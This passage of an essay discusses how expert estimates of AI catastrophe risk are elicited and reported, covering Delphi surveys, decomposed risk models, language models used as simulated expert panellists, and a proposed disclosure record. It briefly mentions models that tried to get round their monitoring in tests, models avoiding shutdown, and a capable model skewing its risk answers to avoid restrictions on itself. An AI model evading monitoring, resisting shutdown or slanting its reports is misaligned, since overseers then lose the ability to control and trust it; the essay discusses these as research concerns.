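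They could adopt the rest of the directive with almost no effort. For instance, the engineer whose model tried to get round its monitoring in 3 of 200 tests could add that she ran the tests herself and that she assumes later models will behave similarly. She could give her probability of a catastrophe, and say in a separate sentence that her confidence is low because nobody has tested that assumption. Robins already followed the rule about explaining changes when he gave his reasons for raising his p(doom).

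The 2002 estimate already contained confidence levels and dissents, so labels alone wouldn't have prevented its mistakes. Someone also has to check whether the sources justify the labels. Intelligence agencies can let an independent reviewer with a security clearance read the original reports. When employees of AI companies base a warning or a reassurance on confidential tests, outsiders would similarly need a reviewer who has seen the results and has no stake in the company.

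## How AI risk judgements should be elicited and reported

Researchers have begun trying methods like these on AI risk. Some have run panels whose members exchange written reasons, others have split a risk into many small estimates, and two researchers have replaced the human experts with language models.

### A panel on 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 people with experience of AI risk about 24 dangers, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds of answers between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three.

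Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

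| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

With no new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic safeguards, and none fell below 5%.

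Saeri and colleagues warn that these averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and the true risk could easily lie outside them. The organisers chose the 10% threshold only for comparison and note that small changes to their definitions could move a risk across it.

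The sample may have been unusually worried. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Others joined through professional networks or signed up on a public form. The organisers accept that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their colleagues. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company.

The 18 risk estimates also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe without knowing how the risks are related. With a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if a single event would set off all 18. The study didn't measure how the risks are related, and its categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

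### What counted as a catastrophe

The most serious problem with the headline result is that "catastrophic" is so broad. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and its top level included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, and a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. One expert who answered 20% might have been thinking of a million deaths, and another of a financial loss like Katrina's.

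The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot with six experts, because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that its estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own study's highest figure is about 60 times the top of that range. Some of the difference must arise because their study used a threshold 800 times lower and included nine other kinds of harm, but nobody can say how much. Future organisers could avoid this problem by asking about deaths and financial losses separately, probably for fewer than 24 risks.

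Participants' comments revealed two further ambiguities that their ratings alone would not have shown. One expert discussed a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths, or only the ones that another method would have prevented. Participants also interpreted questions about harm to AI systems themselves in very different ways, so the organisers left those ratings out of their main charts.

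The study includes three to five excerpts from the comments on each risk, far more than most surveys provide. The organisers chose them partly because they reflected views that several people held, but they don't report how many people held each view. Most of the excerpts appear without the writer's estimate, so a reader can see why somebody might fear a concentration of power, but not whether the people who gave that reason put the risk at 5% or 50%.

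### Building a risk from smaller estimates

Murray and colleagues ask experts about the parts of a scenario instead of the whole. For a cyberattack, they estimate how many groups might attempt it, how often each would try, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They first estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, relying heavily on past incidents. They then ask experts how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI model that could reliably solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer under the IDEA protocol, and a simulation combines their answers.

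Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 cybercrime gangs each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If experts think a new AI model would raise the number of attempts per gang to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $225 million. A reader who accepts the extra attempts but doubts the higher success rate can keep the rate at 2% and get $150 million. The reader couldn't make this correction if the experts had given only a single estimate of "the risk from AI-enabled cybercrime".

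The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice false reasoning. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates to check, after secretly replacing three of them and their rationales with false ones. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past cases. A false rationale about loss of control might be much harder to spot.

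After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues listed what is still wrong with AI risk models in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Some of the team, including Murray, build these models themselves, which makes their criticisms more persuasive.

Most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, all five succeed about 3% of the time. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the attack works 50% of the time. An analyst could try to estimate how each pair of steps is related, but this requires ten estimates for five steps and 45 for ten steps.

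Adding detail also has drawbacks. Experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, and Murray and colleagues warn that the combined result might not describe any attack that could happen. Workshop participants feared that more detail would give a false sense of accuracy where data are poor. Models also leave scenarios out. Murray and colleagues model only a selection of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that the taxonomies they mention would produce. A total based on only some scenarios is more like a minimum than a best guess, so an official shouldn't use it to declare a system safe.

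Because nobody can check a risk model's final figure against past AI catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model, for example with a trial that measures how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They also favour building several risk models with different structures. If these disagree about the total damage but agree about which precaution would prevent most of it, they are still useful to an official.

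Their most practical proposal is a running list of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for each and how much confidence each deserves. The model's maintainers would review the list when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, without waiting for a fixed date.

### Language models as panellists

These models need hundreds of estimates, and few people understand both AI and the field in question. Lorenz and Fritz therefore got the estimates from panels of five simulated experts, each a language model told to reason like, for example, a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another language model summarised their reasons between rounds.

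The researchers asked the panels to estimate how well various AI agents had performed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with stronger models, were typically wrong by 4 to 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the panels' estimates got much worse, so the panels had been using that information.

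Simulated experts could also come about as close to human experts as the humans came to each other. Two human panels that answered the same questions about malware differed by 16.6 points on average, and the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by 5 points. The simulation can therefore imitate a panel, but this doesn't show that the simulation or the panel is right, especially about the distant dates and open-ended counts on which they disagreed most.

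A simulated panel also has less variety than its size suggests. Five personas that used the same language model differed by only 2.4 points in the first round, and by 0.5 points after seeing a summary of each other's reasons. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points at that stage. The answers of five personas on one model are therefore not very independent, and their narrow final spread is a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Individual panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

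In one case, a question about ransom payments, the written reasons showed why the simulated panels gave much lower figures than the human experts. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount that payers give, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median.

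Jackson and colleagues raise the deeper objection that this method asks AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. A very capable model might recognise that its answers could lead to restrictions on models like itself, and people would have no outside evidence to check those answers against. For now, the safest use is probably to run a simulated panel before a human one, to find badly worded questions while they are still easy to fix. Organisers should label any simulated estimate clearly and never include it in a count of experts.

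### Dissent in the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The report reviews published research instead of polling people for probabilities. It points out gaps in the evidence and generally describes disagreements in words. For example, it says that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

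Saying that experts' views differ widely avoids false precision and doesn't hide the disagreement behind an average. But the statement would be true whether experts were evenly split or only one in twenty dissented. The report would be more useful if it added, for each major dispute, roughly how many contributors took each side, what evidence each side relied on and what finding would settle it.

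Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked the idea of an AI body modelled on the IPCC, but they worried that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to political pressure and made its past reports too cautious. An AI body would face similar pressure from companies and governments. Recording dissent would make it harder for either to tone down or exaggerate a warning unnoticed.

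It also helps to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Saeri and colleagues note that better evidence could show which groups AI is likely to harm. That evidence couldn't settle who ought to prevent the harm, because experts disagree about how to share blame between the companies that build AI and those that supply its computing power.

### Does giving reasons improve judgement?

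All of these methods assume that it is worth asking experts for their reasons. Reasons clearly help readers, but giving them could make the expert's own judgement better or worse.

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how confident they were in their answers. People are usually overconfident on such questions, but participants who first listed reasons for and against both answers judged their chances of being right more accurately. In a second experiment, participants wrote a reason for their chosen answer, a reason against it, or both. Only writing a reason against it improved their confidence judgements. A form that just asks "Why do you think so?" may therefore not reduce overconfidence.

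Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) found that analysing reasons can also make judgements worse. They had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the trained tasters' ranking (a correlation of about 0.55). The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. These students had probably focused on qualities that were easy to put into words, such as lumpiness, and changed their opinions to match.

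The two results are compatible. People have a lifetime of feedback about which foods they enjoy, so analysis can disrupt a judgement that was already good. Experts on AI catastrophe have had no such feedback, so analysis is less likely to disrupt a good intuition, and they have more reason to fear overconfidence. But neither experiment tested forecasts of rare disasters, and a similar experiment on AI questions that resolve within a year would be worth running.

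Organisers can protect against both dangers by asking for a number first, then the strongest reason against it, then supporting reasons, and finally a revised number. If they keep both numbers, they can later check which was more accurate on resolved questions.

### Invented reasons, secrets, anonymity and cost

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their judgement. In an experiment that Wilson and Richard Nisbett described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

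Readers shouldn't assume that the reasons an expert gives for an estimate produced it. Lorenz and Fritz studied the reasons human and simulated experts gave for their estimates of ransomware risk. The human experts had moved towards their panel's average between rounds, but rarely said so in their reasons. The researchers also sorted the reasons into 11 types, such as appeals to past attack rates. After they allowed for the question and the panel, the types of reason someone gave explained only about another 2% of the variation in the estimates, though finer categories might have explained more.

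Organisers can ask experts how much their probability estimate would change if each reason they gave turned out to be false. If an expert would still say 15% without the reason she named as her main one, that reason wasn't the main basis for her estimate. Organisers should also let experts answer "mostly a hunch", since an expert who has to give a reason will usually find one.

An expert's estimate may rest on confidential evidence, such as tests that her employer won't publish or details that would help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues propose several levels of disclosure, in which the public sees the general structure of the argument and trusted reviewers see the sensitive parts. They also want legal protection for people who report an unfixed danger in good faith. Even an expert who can't describe the evidence can usually say what kind it is, when she saw it, who else has checked it,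 and what her estimate would be without it. Readers can then compare her two estimates to see how much they are taking on trust.

Anonymity lets people speak against their employers or change their minds without embarrassment, but it also hides their competence and interests. Organisers can verify each person's background privately and publish their answers under a code, so that readers can connect one person's numbers, reasons, field and type of employer. Organisers need to keep the field and employer categories broad. The Delphi study had only nine people from leading AI companies, so also publishing their job titles and countries could easily identify someone.

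The most common reason for leaving all of this out is the time it takes. If a full record takes two hours, 1,500 survey respondents would need 3,000 hours. Organisers could instead ask everyone for a number and only 150 people, chosen at random, for the full record, which would take 300 hours. Because of the random selection, these people's reasons would fairly represent everyone's, unless many of them refused. For a remark to a journalist, two sentences giving the event, the date and the main reason may be enough.

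### What a record should contain

Existing guidelines cover much of what a reader needs. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser advises authors to help readers work out how far to change their minds by indicating which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support it has. A claim might rest on a careful review of studies, a quick look at one study, a conversation with a specialist or a personal impression, and readers should give these very different weight.

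Two other guidelines deal with groups of experts in health research. CREDES (2017), which came out of work on Delphi studies in palliative care, tells organisers to define consensus before they start, report the results of every round, and remember that experts can agree and still be wrong. ACCORD (2024) is a 35-item checklist for reporting any consensus method. It covers, among other things, how organisers chose the experts and worded each question, whether participants could explain their answers, and who funded the study.

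None of these guidelines is about one person's opinion on AI risk, so the record below adapts and extends them. It also borrows from Directive 203 for intelligence analysts. Items marked "Added" don't come from a guideline but respond to the problems with expert opinion described above.

| Item | Basis |
|---|---|
| The exact question, including every outcome that counts | ACCORD |
| The date of the answer, the deadline for the event and any conditions | Added |
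| The expert's relevant competence | ACCORD |
| The parts of the answer that the expert takes on trust | Added |
| Employer, funding and other interests | ACCORD |
| The main evidence, with sources and the weight it carries | Muehlhauser |
| Assumptions, kept separate from evidence | Directive 203 |
| The strongest contrary evidence | Added, following Koriat and colleagues |
| The inside view and the all-things-considered view | Added |
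| What would change the expert's mind | Directive 203 |
| How far each such finding would move the estimate | Added |

An expert who has very little evidence should also say so in the record. Lohn's separate figures for belief and ignorance are one way to do this, but a plain sentence is usually enough.

### What surveys and news stories should add

A survey's organisers should publish the items above for the survey as a whole, and also:

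- how they found the experts, how many they invited, and how many answered each question in each round (ACCORD and CREDES)
- their definition of consensus, fixed in advance, and any disagreement that remained (CREDES)
- what they paid participants, and what part the funder played (ACCORD)
- the full spread of answers, with separate results for each wording of a question (added)
- how many people relied on each main reason, and what estimates those people gave (added)

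The Delphi study does well on most of the guideline items. It names its funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and reports that the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the results. It is less clear about how it defines consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The main text requires more than 60% of experts to choose the middle rating, while an appendix puts the threshold at 50%. Readers can see this discrepancy only because the organisers published both figures.

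A journalist has much less space. The following items, all added, would prevent most of the misunderstandings that surveys of AI researchers have caused:

- the event, the deadline and the conditions, in the same sentence as the number
- whether a percentage is a probability or a share of the experts
- when the experts answered, and what fraction of those invited did so
- one main reason for the estimate and the best reason to doubt it
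- a link to the exact question

The headline "Experts see a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI weapons and cyberattacks" would be accurate, but most readers would misunderstand it. A fairer sentence, still short enough for a news story, would be: "In late 2025, experts in one study estimated, on average, a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks would cause extreme harm by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody added AI-specific safeguards."

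### A 15% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells a reporter that there is "a 15% chance of catastrophe". Her full record might look like this. Everything in it is invented except the analysis by Chan and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will people lose control of AI systems, with the result that more than 10% of humanity dies by the end of 2040? |
| Date and conditions | Answered on 1 October 2026, assuming that no law or treaty halts AI development |
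| Competence | Eight years of testing AI systems |
| Taken on trust | The likely number of deaths, from two colleagues who study disasters |
| Interests | Owns shares in her employer |
| Inside view | 24%: a 60% chance that AI able to overpower humanity exists in time, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and an 80% chance that this kills more than 10% of humanity |
| All-things-considered view | 15%, halfway between her 24% and the 6% that she thinks well-informed people who disagree with her would give |
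| Main evidence | For the 60%, the analysis by Chan and colleagues. For the 50%, confidential tests in which a model tried to get round its monitoring. An outside reviewer has seen the results. Without them, she would say 40% |
| Assumption | Much more capable models will behave like the one she tested |
| Strongest contrary evidence | The monitoring caught every attempt, and developers may be able to correct this behaviour in weaker models first |
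| What would change her mind | Independent tests in 2028 of how often the best models try to avoid being switched off. If they rarely try, her 50% would fall to 20%. If they often try, it would rise to 70%. Otherwise it would stay the same |
| How likely she thinks each result is | Rarely 20%, often 30%, in between 50% |

Without the record, the reporter's readers would have known only that the expert was worried. They can now see that her 15% is the probability of something far worse than a $100 billion loss, and that it can't be compared directly with someone else's estimate of 15% by 2100.

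They can also check her arithmetic. Her three probabilities multiply to 24%, and the average of 24% and 6% is 15%. Her expectations about the 2028 tests are consistent too, because 20% of 20, 30% of 70 and 50% of 50 add up to 50%, her present estimate. If they had added up to 60%, she should already have raised her estimate.

A sceptic who thinks that people would nearly always regain control before many had died can change the 80% to 10%, which reduces the inside view from 24% to 3%. The sceptic and the researcher then know that they disagree mostly about what would happen after a loss of control. The researcher took the 80% on trust from two colleagues who study disasters, so the sceptic should question them.

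The record also prevents double counting. A reader already persuaded by Chan and colleagues shouldn't treat the researcher's 60% as fresh evidence. Her main addition is the confidential tests, which raised her probability of loss of control from 40% to 50%. In odds, that is a change from 2:3 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This is modest evidence, and much less than readers might expect from an insider who warns of catastrophe. An official also consulting sceptical forecasters should use the researcher's 24%, because she already took the views of people like them into account in reaching her 15%.

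Nobody can tell from the record whether 50% is the right probability of loss of control. The reviewer can confirm that the tests happened as the expert described, but can't confirm that much more capable models will behave the same way. In 2028, readers can see what the independent tests find and whether the expert changes her estimate by as much as she promised.
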